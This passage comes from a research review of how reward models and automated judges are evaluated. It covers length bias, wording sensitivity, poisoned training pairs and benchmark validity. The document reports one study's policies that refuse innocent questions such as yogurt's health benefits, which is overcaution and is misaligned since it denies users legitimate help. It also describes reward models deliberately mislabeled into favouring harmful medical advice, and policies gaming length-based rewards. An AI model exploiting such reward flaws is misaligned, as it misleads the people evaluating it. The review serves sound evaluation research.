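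The researchers then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length. This reward was 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when a response has exactly L tokens, and L was between 120 and 250 depending on the dataset. A group of prompted OpenAI models judged the resulting policies on 500 prompts. The table gives win rates against the SFT model.

| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
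| PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of 8 SFT responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The margin of error is about 4 points, so the first two rows are indistinguishable. A reader who saw only PPO's 58% to 63% would have credited the reward model with an improvement that a formula based on length could produce.

However, the prompted judges rewarded more than length. On WebGPT, responses from the policy trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens but did better than the longest of eight SFT responses, which averaged 141. Training on the formula without a KL penalty produced longer responses on WebGPT and RLCD but lower win rates, of 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length by adding description.

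### When a longer answer is better

A longer answer may be better because it includes something the shorter one leaves out, such as the oven temperature in a recipe. Singhal and colleagues accept that it can be legitimate to optimize for length for this reason. A judge has a length bias only if its scores rise with length more than people's preferences do.

Long answers can help a method on one task and hurt it on another. Xue and colleagues used their DeBERTa judge to compare DPO with Chain-of-Hindsight. DPO won 48.4% of comparisons and lost 39.6% on Anthropic's dialogue data, but won 46.0% and lost 50.0% on Reddit summaries. They again point to DPO's longer responses, which are preferred in the dialogue data but not in the summary data.

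That explanation is doubtful for the summaries, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that raters preferred somewhat longer summaries of Reddit posts. The DPO summary that Xue and colleagues print copies most of its text from the post, and at temperature 1 the model added a name and a date that were not in the post. The judge may have penalized copying and invented details, which tend to make a summary longer.

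A judge that overrates length usually gives inflated scores to PPO, DPO and best-of-n with a similar reward model, because these methods tend to lengthen responses. It underrates SFT on short examples and methods designed to keep answers brief.

### Length-matched scoring

A researcher can apply the same binning to any two policies. In this invented example, each policy wrote 100 responses.

| Tokens | A: responses | A: mean score | B: responses | B: mean score | B's lead |
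|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–99 | 60 | 0.0 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 100–149 | 30 | 1.0 | 30 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 150–199 | 10 | 2.0 | 60 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| All | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

B leads by 1.0 overall. Averaging B's lead across the length bins, weighted by their 70, 60 and 70 responses, gives (70 × 0.3 + 60 × 0.1 − 70 × 0.1)/200 = 0.10, so only a tenth of the lead remains when responses of similar length are compared.

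B's average lead depends on how the length bins are weighted. It would be 0.20 with A's distribution of lengths and zero with B's. The leads in each bin are more informative than any single average, since here they show that B is better at short answers and slightly worse at long ones.

Binning also mixes prompts. A's long responses may answer different questions from B's, so the constant C(x) no longer cancels. To avoid this, a researcher can draw several responses per prompt from each policy and compare only responses to the same prompt whose lengths differ by less than, say, 10%. This leaves out prompts on which the two policies never write answers of similar length.

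Matching responses by length can also hide real improvements. If B beats A because it adds a 30-token safety warning, matching will hide part of that advantage. If B's lead differs greatly with and without matching, the conclusion depends on whether the extra text was useful, and people would have to read some of it to find out.

### Refusing to discuss yogurt

Some reward models give high scores to refusals even when the question is innocent. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, found this while testing MAESTRO, a method that trains one policy to follow a stated balance of goals. Each prompt starts with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and PPO trains the policy to raise a weighted average of the scores for those goals. The harmlessness and helpfulness scores came from two small reward models based on GPT-2, each trained on the matching part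 of HH-RLHF.

When the instruction put most of the weight on harmlessness, the policies refused harmless questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a held-out harmlessness model gave them low ones. The problem affected MAESTRO and the methods it was compared with because they all used the same training reward models.

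Lee and colleagues describe the scores as changing sign between the two models. The sign alone proves little, since zero is arbitrary on most reward models' scales. The results from the held-out judges are more convincing. Once harmlessness had more than half the weight, giving it more weight lowered both the harmlessness and the helpfulness scores.

The training reward model probably learned to reward refusals because its data consisted mainly of prompts that called for caution. If refusing was nearly always the better choice in that data, the model had few examples of when refusing is wrong.

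The reversal did not appear on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful requests. Refusal is usually the right response to these requests, so a judge that recognizes harm and one that rewards every refusal give similar scores.

| Judge | Score for refusing a harmful request | Score for refusing an innocent question |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes harm | High | Low |
| Rewards every refusal | High | High |

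BeaverTails prompts mostly test the first kind of refusal, so agreement between judges on them cannot show that either judge recognizes harm, although Lee and colleagues treat BeaverTails as the cleaner of their two held-out comparisons. Some of the prompts are also arguably innocent. Asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the MAESTRO policy named deer and ducks when told to be entirely helpful, but refused when told to be entirely harmless. Hunting is legal in many places, so two judges that scored this refusal highly could both be wrong.

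The same is true of the yogurt question. If the held-out judge had also rewarded the refusal, the two scores would have agreed and the error would have been harder to notice. Their disagreement shows that at least one judge was wrong. The held-out judge is more credible here because hardly anyone would want a model to refuse this question, not because it was held out.

A judge that overrates refusals scores policies trained heavily for harmlessness too high and policies that answer sensitive but legitimate questions too low. Testing only on harmful requests has a similar effect, even with a perfect judge. Suppose policy A refuses 98% of harmful requests and 30% of innocent ones, while policy B refuses 94% of harmful requests and 2% of innocent ones. On harmful requests alone, A scores four points higher. On an equal mix of harmful and innocent requests, A responds appropriately 84% of the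 time and B 96%. Researchers should therefore include innocent questions, especially ones that resemble harmful requests, and report the two refusal rates separately.

### Twenty-eight changes that should not matter

If two responses keep their meaning but change their wording, a good judge should still rank them the same way. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested this by altering pairs from RewardBench in 28 ways that should preserve either the meaning or the ranking. There are three groups:

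- fixed templates, which add quotation marks, spaces around punctuation or a meaningless phrase
- noise like that in real text, including paraphrases, typing errors and text translated into Spanish and back
- changes for particular subjects, such as renaming the variables in a program or adding a "jailbreak" prompt to a harmful request

One study tested how 28 changes to the inputs affected ten reward models that did well on RewardBench. Seven of the models gave scores, and three were language models that picked a winner. Accuracy fell substantially for small and large models of both kinds, in many cases to below the 50% expected from guessing. The scoring model with the highest original accuracy no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 changes.

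One of the largest errors came from answer formatting in RewardBench's mathematics problems, where every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. A reward model that relies on the box would score a policy fine-tuned on boxed solutions higher than an equally accurate policy that gives its answers in ordinary sentences.

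Some of the other changes, such as adding the comment "# bad" after each correct line of code, are much harsher than anything in a normal comparison. Paraphrasing is closer to the way two policies' answers differ. For a conventional reward model that the researchers trained themselves, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 5.0 points on ordinary chat, 6.6 on difficult chat, 11.8 on safety and 4.9 on reasoning. At least that share of verdicts must have changed, and probably more, because some wrong verdicts will have become right. But a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have changed the meaning of some.

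To make a reward model less sensitive to wording, Wu and colleagues added a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. For a response y with a human rating s and a paraphrase y′, training minimizes

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))².

A larger α forces the two scores closer together, and the experiments use α = 10. The table compares accuracy with and without the penalty, averaged over all the changes that apply to each category.

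| Category | Standard, original | Standard, changed | With penalty, original | With penalty, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty helped with changes that the model had never seen in training, but it also lowered accuracy on the original pairs by 1.7 to 5.7 points. That is partly why the drop in accuracy from the original to the changed pairs shrank in every category. On safety, the model with the penalty was less accurate on the changed pairs too. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contained no safety examples.

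They also used both reward models to select best-of-64 responses and to train on them. The responses from the model with the penalty won up to 59% of comparisons. Llama 3 70B judged this test and had also written the training paraphrases, so a judge with no part in the training data would have made the result more convincing.

### The question in the prompt and the chat template

A judge's ranking of two responses can also change when only the prompt changes. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested five well-known reward models on pairs of everyday situations from the ETHICS dataset, where the task was to score the more pleasant situation higher.

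At first, every prompt was "Is the following situation pleasant for the person?", and the response was the situation itself. The five models' accuracies ranged from 0.417 to 0.585, which is close to guessing. When the prompt instead asked for a description of a pleasant situation, accuracies rose to between 0.693 and 0.787. On pairs about everyday morality, a similar change raised accuracies from between 0.394 and 0.893 to between 0.959 and 0.996. The 70-billion-parameter model rose from 0.394, the lowest accuracy before the change, to 0.996, the highest after it.

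The original prompt made little sense, because a description of someone's day does not answer a yes-or-no question. The low accuracies therefore came from how the researchers posed the task, as Ghazaryan and Dönmez acknowledge. A reader who saw only those results could have concluded that the models had no grasp of pleasure or morality.

Prompt wording also affected a test for stereotypes. With no instruction in the prompt, InternLM2-7B scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. With an instruction to continue the text, the share fell to about 13%, and the model behaved like the other four.

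Identical inputs did not always get the same ranking when Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed only the batch size, the number of texts scored at once. This changed 0.2% to 4.3% of verdicts about stereotypes and 2% to 20% of verdicts on pairs of sentences that differed mainly in a pronoun. Batch size can affect how rounding errors accumulate, which can change the ranking when two scores are almost equal. The same problem could affect comparisons between successive checkpoints or other policies with very similar outputs. One remedy is to count very small score differences as ties.

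These results suggest that using the wrong chat template could also make a judge less accurate. A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's message from the response, and it differs between model families. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not test the effect of a wrong template; they changed only the words of the user's message. But if one sentence can move a judge from near guessing to about 70% accuracy, the wrong markers could plausibly do similar damage, because they also make the text unlike the judge's training data.

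A missing or extra marker at the end also changes the last token, which is where a standard reward model computes its score. Using the same wrong template for both policies would not make the comparison fair, because the reWordBench results show that the same change to two responses can reverse their ranking. The error would also penalize one policy more than the other if its responses contained leftover markers that the judge processed as ordinary text.

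Before comparing policies, a researcher can reproduce the example scores on the judge's model card, then measure the judge's accuracy on some benchmark pairs with published results. With 500 pairs and a true accuracy of 90%, the result should be within about 2.6 points of the published figure. A larger difference suggests a mistake in the template, the truncation of long responses or the choice of token. These checks may not reveal an error that affects only the researcher's own policies.

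### Removing a bias without losing accuracy

Most corrections target a known bias directly. Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data by removing pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. On Stack, this reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.55 to −0.09, but accuracy also fell, from 70% to 61.9%. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

They had more success with a method that wasn't aimed at length. For each prompt, they added a pair that ranked the rejected response above a good answer to some other prompt. This reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets without lowering accuracy. However, policies trained with these reward models had mixed results against standard PPO, winning 58% of comparisons on Stack but 49% on WebGPT and 44% on RLCD.

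Other corrections leave the reward model's training alone. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared three:

- a length penalty, which subtracts 0.001 points for each character
- local regression, which estimates how much of a score is due to length and subtracts that amount
- their own method, CIRM, which finds units inside the network whose activity follows length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text, and fixes these units at their median values

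CIRM changes less than 2% of the units. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench for two reward models, GRM and FsfairX. A pair is "easy" if the better response has the more elaborate style, and "hard" if the worse response does.

| Correction | GRM, easy | GRM, hard | GRM, overall | FsfairX, easy | FsfairX, hard | FsfairX, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
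| Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Local regression | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| CIRM | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

A judge with no preference for style should be about equally accurate on easy and hard pairs. GRM met this standard after local regression, and its overall accuracy rose slightly. After CIRM, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard pairs was still 39 points for GRM and 40 for FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues treat the small drop in accuracy on easy pairs as a strength of CIRM, but that is questionable for a judge. If a reward model is right on easy pairs because it scores elaborate responses higher, removing that bias should lower its accuracy on them.

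Local regression overcorrected FsfairX, making it 20 points more accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones. The corrected model would have penalized detailed answers. The same correction can suit one reward model and distort another, so researchers need to check it on the judge they plan to use.

Whether a length correction appears to work also depends on whether the final evaluation adjusts for length. Shinoda and colleagues used GRM, with and without the length penalty, to label data for training Llama 3 8B with DPO. A prompted judge then compared the trained models' responses with GPT-4 Turbo's. The penalty shortened the responses by 28%. It lowered the unadjusted win rate from 47.5% to 40.2% but raised the length-adjusted win rate from 37.5% to 44.5%.

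CIRM raised the ordinary win rate to 50.1% and the adjusted win rate to 41.9%. But with Gemma 2 9B as the policy, CIRM with GRM raised the adjusted win rate by only 0.4 points and lowered the ordinary one by 0.6. CIRM also requires researchers to name and measure each bias in advance, so it would not have corrected the high scores for refusing the yogurt question.

### A thousand pairs on one subject

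A reward model can also acquire errors far outside the subject of its latest training data. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further trained two strong public reward models on 1,000 pairs of advice about either medicine or personal finance, deliberately labeling the harmful response in each pair as the better one. One harmful response told a parent that there was usually no need to rush a two-year-old to the emergency department after a first seizure with fever.

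They then tested the reward models on 799 new pairs covering eight subjects, including careers, law, home repairs and computer security. A different language model had written these pairs, so the reward models could not succeed just by recognizing one writer's style. Earlier work had found emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful behavior from narrow training to unrelated subjects, in ordinary language models. The table gives results for the reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B.

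| Measure | Original | After politeness training | After medical training | After financial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice scored higher | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Harmful answer to an open-ended question scored higher | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |
| RewardBench 2, overall | 83.8% | not reported | 78.5% | 79.0% |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 96.3% | not reported | 85.3% | 89.8% |

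On subjects other than the one used in training, the reward model scored the harmful advice higher in 86.0% of pairs after medical training and 97.3% after financial training. The effect was weakest on relationships, where the medically trained model scored the harmful advice higher in 55% of pairs.

RewardBench 2 would not have exposed the problem. The corrupted models lost only about five points overall and still outscored the study's other original reward model, which scored 77.9%. Someone choosing a judge by benchmark score could have picked a model that nearly always preferred dangerous advice.

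The politeness training was a control that used 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer in each pair marked as better. It barely changed the model's choices between sound and harmful advice, but it cut the average lead of sound advice from 37 points to 3. Researchers who adapt a judge to their own subject should therefore expect the meaning of a one-point gap to change, even when the new data is harmless.

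This narrowing may help explain why so few pairs were enough. After 10 of the 63 training steps, sound advice's lead had already fallen to 8 or 9 points, but the model still preferred sound advice in over 90% of pairs. The model's representations of sound and harmful responses had moved much closer together, so a further shift of a few degrees could reverse their order. Puri and Prakash did not test whether the reversal could happen without this narrowing.

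The result comes from deliberate mislabeling, so it does not show how much damage a few accidental errors would do. Both reward models came from the same developer, and nearly every result comes from a single training run. The corrupted models still preferred the safe answer in most RewardBench 2 safety tests, so they had learned to favor one kind of plausible bad advice rather than harm in general. Puri and Prakash did not train a policy with the corrupted models, but as judges these models would already favor a policy that gives dangerous, reassuring advice over one that gives sound advice. A few dozen pairs of sound and harmful advice on the subject being tested would be enough to reveal a reversal this large.

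## Checking the judge against human votes and benchmark accuracy

Puri and Prakash's corrupted reward models still did well on a general benchmark, so a good benchmark score does not prove that a reward model is fit to compare language models. A more direct test is to have the reward model rank language models that people have already ranked, then compare the two rankings. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) expect most users to skip this test and choose a judge by its accuracy on pairs of single responses.

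### How an accurate judge can rank two systems wrongly

Choosing the better of two responses is a different task from ranking two systems, where a system is a language model with its settings. Suppose people prefer system A's response to system B's on 60% of prompts.

Suppose people prefer A's response on 60% of prompts. A noisy judge picks the response that people prefer 70% of the time, no matter which system wrote it, so it prefers A on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of prompts. A biased judge always agrees with people when they prefer B's response, but when they prefer A's, it picks B's 20% of the time. It agrees with people on 88% of prompts but prefers A on only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. The table gives the approximate chance that each judge ranks A first.

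| Prompts | Noisy judge (70% accurate) | Biased judge (88% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

If a noisy judge is right with probability a on every pair, it multiplies system A's lead over 50% by 2a − 1. At 70% accuracy, a true win rate of 60% for A becomes a measured 54%. A still leads, and more prompts make the judge almost certain to rank the systems correctly, but it needs about six times as many prompts as a perfect judge. More prompts don't remove a bias toward one system. If the bias is large enough to reverse the ranking, they make the judge almost certain to pick the wrong system. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show which system the errors favor.

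### Eight reward models that ranked 63 systems

Gera and colleagues tested 48 judges on this task. Eight were reward models, and the other 40 were ten language models, each prompted in four ways. Every judge scored the responses of 63 systems to the same 500 difficult prompts. They then compared each judge's ranking of the systems with one based on 300,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous responses to their own prompt and pick the better one. Fifty-nine of the 63 systems appear in both rankings.

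They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives τ for seven of the reward models, with systems ranked by mean reward and by average win rate against the other systems.

| Reward model | τ, mean reward | τ, win rate |
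|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.816 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.800 | 0.762 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.786 | 0.780 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.757 | 0.765 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.731 | 0.717 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.728 | 0.716 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 0.716 | 0.712 |

The eighth, Eurus-RM-7B, came last with a τ of about 0.70 or lower. Ichihara and colleagues used it as the judge in their best-of-128 experiment, partly because it did well on RewardBench.

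The best reward model's τ of 0.823 means it put about 9% of system pairs, or roughly 150 of 1,711, in the wrong order. Mean reward did slightly better than win rate for six of the seven models in the table. The theoretical objections to mean reward therefore made little difference here, where every system answered the same prompts.

The best prompted judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had a τ of 0.827, and GPT-4o had 0.822. An 8-billion-parameter reward model did about as well as these much larger language models. The prompted judges' results also depended heavily on how the researchers asked for a verdict. GPT-4o's τ was 0.822 when it compared each response with a fixed reference response, but only about 0.70 when the researchers asked whether a response was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. For most other models, asking for a rating worked better than asking for a comparison. A scalar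 reward model doesn't require this choice, although the wording of the user's prompt can still affect its scores.

### Decisiveness and bias toward particular systems

Some judges gave much more lopsided win rates than human voters did. When people preferred the stronger of two systems about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B often preferred it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues call such a judge decisive. They describe the relationship between human and judge win rates with a curve that has one parameter, α. At α = 1 the two win rates are equal. At α = 2 the curve is

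judge's win rate = 3w² − 2w³,

where w is the human win rate. A human win rate of 60% becomes 65%, and 80% becomes 90%. A rate of 50% stays at 50%, so decisiveness exaggerates a lead without changing who is ahead.

Decisive judges tended to rank systems better, with a correlation of 0.55 between α and τ. Random errors pull win rates toward 50%, so decisive judges may make fewer of them. Human votes are also noisy because they come from many people with different tastes, so even a perfect judge could look decisive by comparison. Some judges may also recognize strong systems by their style. Whatever the cause, a judge's 90% win rate does not mean that 90% of people would agree, and win rates from different judges are not directly comparable.

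To measure a judge's bias, Gera and colleagues subtracted each system's average win rate in the human votes from its average win rate under the judge, after correcting for decisiveness. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. Most also underrated an older version of GPT-4, which ranked 27th in the human votes but had a median rank of 38th across the judges. Judges whose bias varied more between systems tended to rank them worse, with a correlation of −0.56.

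Many judges shared these two biases, so a researcher who checked one judge against another would probably not have noticed them. But part of the apparent bias may come from differences between the prompts that judges and voters saw. The public vote data does not include the prompts or responses, so the judges scored responses to a separate set of prompts chosen to resemble the voters' prompts. A system that does better on the judges' prompts than on the voters' would look overrated.

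### Twenty strong models and 16,038 votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) avoided that problem by giving the judges the same responses that people had voted on. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 pairs of responses from 20 strong models, with votes by 6,120 people. They calculated each reward model's accuracy on single pairs and how well its ranking of the 20 models matched the voters'.

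They also tested nine of the reward models by using them to train language models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model labeled its own set of preference pairs from those responses. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama on each set with DPO. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the trained models and a few untrained ones. The last column gives the resulting ratings, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. The original Llama model scored 1178.

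| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | τ over 20 models | Rating after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.82 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.78 | 1209 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.72 | 1176 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.57 | 1204 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.56 | 1173 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.77 | 1189 |
| Longer response always wins | 59.8% | 0.29 | not tested |
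| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.68 | 1172 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.52 | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.84 | 1173 |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy in the table and the highest τ. Always choosing the longer response was more accurate but gave by far the worst ranking. The noisy and biased judges differed in the same way. Each of the 20 models appears in about 1,600 pairs, so most random errors average out, but errors from a preference for length do not, because they favor the same wordy models every time.

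The noise still makes it harder to tell models apart. On the benchmark's 5,195 hard prompts, the Skywork model gave scores with non-overlapping confidence intervals to only 38% of model pairs, compared with 77% for Athene-RM-70B. A researcher with a few hundred prompts might therefore be better off with Athene, the more accurate model, even though its τ is slightly lower.

Accuracy mattered more for training. Across the nine reward models, the ratings after DPO correlate at about 0.71 with accuracy and 0.06 with τ. The Skywork model was the best at ranking systems, but the copy of Llama trained on its labels did no better than the original. DPO learns from individual pairs, so a wrong label does harm even if the errors would cancel in an average over systems. Frick and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. With only nine models, the 95% interval for the 0.71 correlation runs from about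 0.1 to 0.9, so accuracy is a reasonable guide for choosing a reward model for training, but the experiment does not show how reliable that guide is.

The gains were also modest. The 38-point lead of the best trained model over the original Llama corresponds to winning about 55% of votes.

Prompted judges did somewhat better than reward models on this benchmark. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest τ, at 0.91, and GPT-4o reached 0.86. Several of the prompted judges were closely related to models they ranked, which could have raised or lowered their τ.

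Both studies tested five of the same reward models, and all five had a lower τ here than in Gera and colleagues' test. ArmoRM fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, but InternLM2-7B fell from 0.73 to 0.57 and OffsetBias from 0.77 to 0.52. One likely reason is that Frick and colleagues chose 20 popular models that were all strong, while Gera and colleagues' 63 systems varied more in quality. Strong models are harder to rank against each other than against weak ones. Frick and colleagues' benchmark also covers more than 121 languages, which may have made it harder for reward models trained mostly on English.

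Researchers who compare SFT with DPO on the same base model usually face small differences too, so they can't assume a τ of 0.8 will hold for their comparison. But policies trained from the same base model may write in similar styles, which would reduce the effect of a judge's style biases. Neither study tested this kind of comparison or the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model that judged the Stanford projects.

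The benchmark can also be used to check a reward model for length bias, by looking only at pairs where voters chose the shorter response. Eurus-RM-7B agreed with voters on 40% of these pairs, which is worse than guessing, while Athene-RM-70B agreed on 56% and Nemotron-4-340B on 63%.

### Accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

Most research on whether benchmark accuracy is informative about a reward model concerns its use in training or best-of-n. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same Llama model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the gold model and the others as proxies. For each pair, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, using the gold model's preferences as the right answers. They also optimized a policy against the proxy and measured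 how much of the possible gain in gold score it achieved.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this gain was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which understates it. Their results on label noise are more worrying for anyone who relies on accuracy. With proxies of 70% to 80% accuracy, the gold score under best-of-n hardly fell when the gold model was trained on clean labels, but it fell for nearly every proxy when 15% of the gold model's labels had been flipped.

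They also worked out what accuracy would imply if a proxy made only random errors. Let both true quality and the errors follow normal distributions. They write that the resulting equations are too complex to solve analytically, but there is a short solution:

real share of a gain in score = cos²(π × error rate on pairs).

| Accuracy on pairs | Real share of a gain in score |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
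| 70% | 35% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

The 75% row describes the judge from the earlier discussion of regressional Goodhart, whose errors had the same variance as true quality. Even under the most favorable assumptions, best-of-n with a 70% accurate reward model improves true quality by only about a third as much as the model's scores indicate. Wen and colleagues found proxies well off the predicted curve, which suggests that the proxies' errors were not all random.

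Benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-n results most closely when the benchmark used the same kind of prompt as the task. Best-of-n results on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics pairs, 0.29 with accuracy on chat pairs and 0.24 with accuracy on code pairs. This pattern did not hold for PPO, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes a policy's answers to others.

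### How the benchmark's pairs affect its usefulness

A benchmark can also mislead because of how its pairs were built. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 reward models on mathematics, where a response is right or wrong whatever people think of it. The paper measured how far each model's score and actual accuracy diverged as best-of-n used more responses. It then tried 16 ways of building a benchmark and calculated how much of the variation in this divergence each one explained (r²). The table shows four of them for one of the paper's two policies.

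| Correct response | Wrong response | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | From GPT-4 without RLHF (as in RewardBench) | 0.03 |
| Written by a person | From a randomly chosen model | 0.25 |
| The person's solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | From a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

When GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions step by step, keeping the mathematics the same, r² rose from 0.25 to 0.82. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could do well or badly on the original pairs because of how it treats short answers, without checking the mathematics. Wu and colleagues found a similar flaw in the same part of RewardBench by swapping the answer formats.

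This problem matters for judging as much as for training, but the r² values themselves apply only to best-of-n on mathematics.

Kim and colleagues warn against building a benchmark purely to predict overoptimization. A design that explained about 90% of the drift had an r² of only 0.74 with the results of PPO training, while another design exceeded 0.83. They interpret this as an example of Goodhart's law. With only 14 reward models, though, the difference could easily be due to chance, and choosing the best of 16 designs on those same models overstates how good that design is.

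### RewardBench 2 and shared lineage

The strongest evidence for a benchmark comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them new questions from real users. A reward model usually has to pick the one good response out of four, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Models that did well on the original RewardBench score about 20 points lower on this one.

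Each of 113 reward models chose the best of 16 responses from one policy on seven standard tests. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average test result of the responses it chose was 0.87. The reward models ranged widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation, so the benchmark may be less useful for choosing between two good ones.

The benchmark was also much less useful for PPO. Among 17 reward models, those with very low scores produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some top-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy at all. These had started from a different model than the policy. For example, a reward model might be built on Llama Instruct and the policy on Tulu, another model derived from Llama. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to build the reward model from the same lineage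 as the policy.

Someone choosing a judge should not follow that advice, because Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that a judge that shares the policy's lineage may also share errors with the reward model used to train the policy.

The 0.87 does not transfer directly to judging either, because all the candidates in best-of-16 come from one policy. A judge's bias toward one policy over another would therefore cause no errors on this test.

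One part of the benchmark does test whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally good answers, which matters for mean reward. It asks questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. A judge that scores "red" two points above "green" would give two equally good policies different mean rewards if one said "red" more often. The model with the highest overall score, 84.1, got 81.2 on this part, while another with an overall score of 75.5 got 67.4.

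### The quality of the highest-scoring responses

Average accuracy may also hide errors among the responses that a reward model scores highest. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, propose a measure of the quality of these responses, called RETA. They drew 256 responses to each of 100 helpfulness prompts from Llama 2 7B and had GPT-4 rate them all. RETA at one quarter is the average rating of the quarter of responses that a reward model scores highest, divided by the average rating of all responses. A reward model that scored at random would get 1, and the quarter that GPT-4 rated highest got 1.184.

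| Reward model | Accuracy on test pairs | RETA at one quarter | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 70.6% | 1.063 | 34% |
| DeBERTa-0.3B | 71.7% | 1.061 | 33% |
| Ziya-7B | 65.7% | 1.039 | 21% |
| RAFT-3B | 83.3% | 1.036 | 20% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63.2% | 1.032 | 17% |

RAFT-3B had the highest accuracy of the ten reward models tested but the second-lowest RETA. Its developers had trained it specifically for the dataset the test pairs came from, and Chen and colleagues suspect that some test data leaked into its training. It agreed with GPT-4 on only 43% of pairs of Llama 2's responses.

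The DeBERTa model, which Pant used as the judge, came second despite being the smallest. It agreed with GPT-4 on 77% of the pairs of Llama 2 responses, which is higher than its accuracy on Anthropic's pairs or on UltraFeedback. But the quality of its picks began to decline as Chen and colleagues looked at smaller top fractions, so it was better at finding a good quarter than the best few.

RETA is most relevant to selecting responses or filtering data. It also matters for judging if one of the policies being compared produces mostly high-scoring responses, as best-of-n does by design. Like best-of-16, RETA uses responses from a single policy, so it cannot detect whether a reward model favors one system over another. It also uses GPT-4's ratings as the ground truth. Chen and colleagues left the link between RETA and RLHF results for future work.

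### Five judges and nine systems

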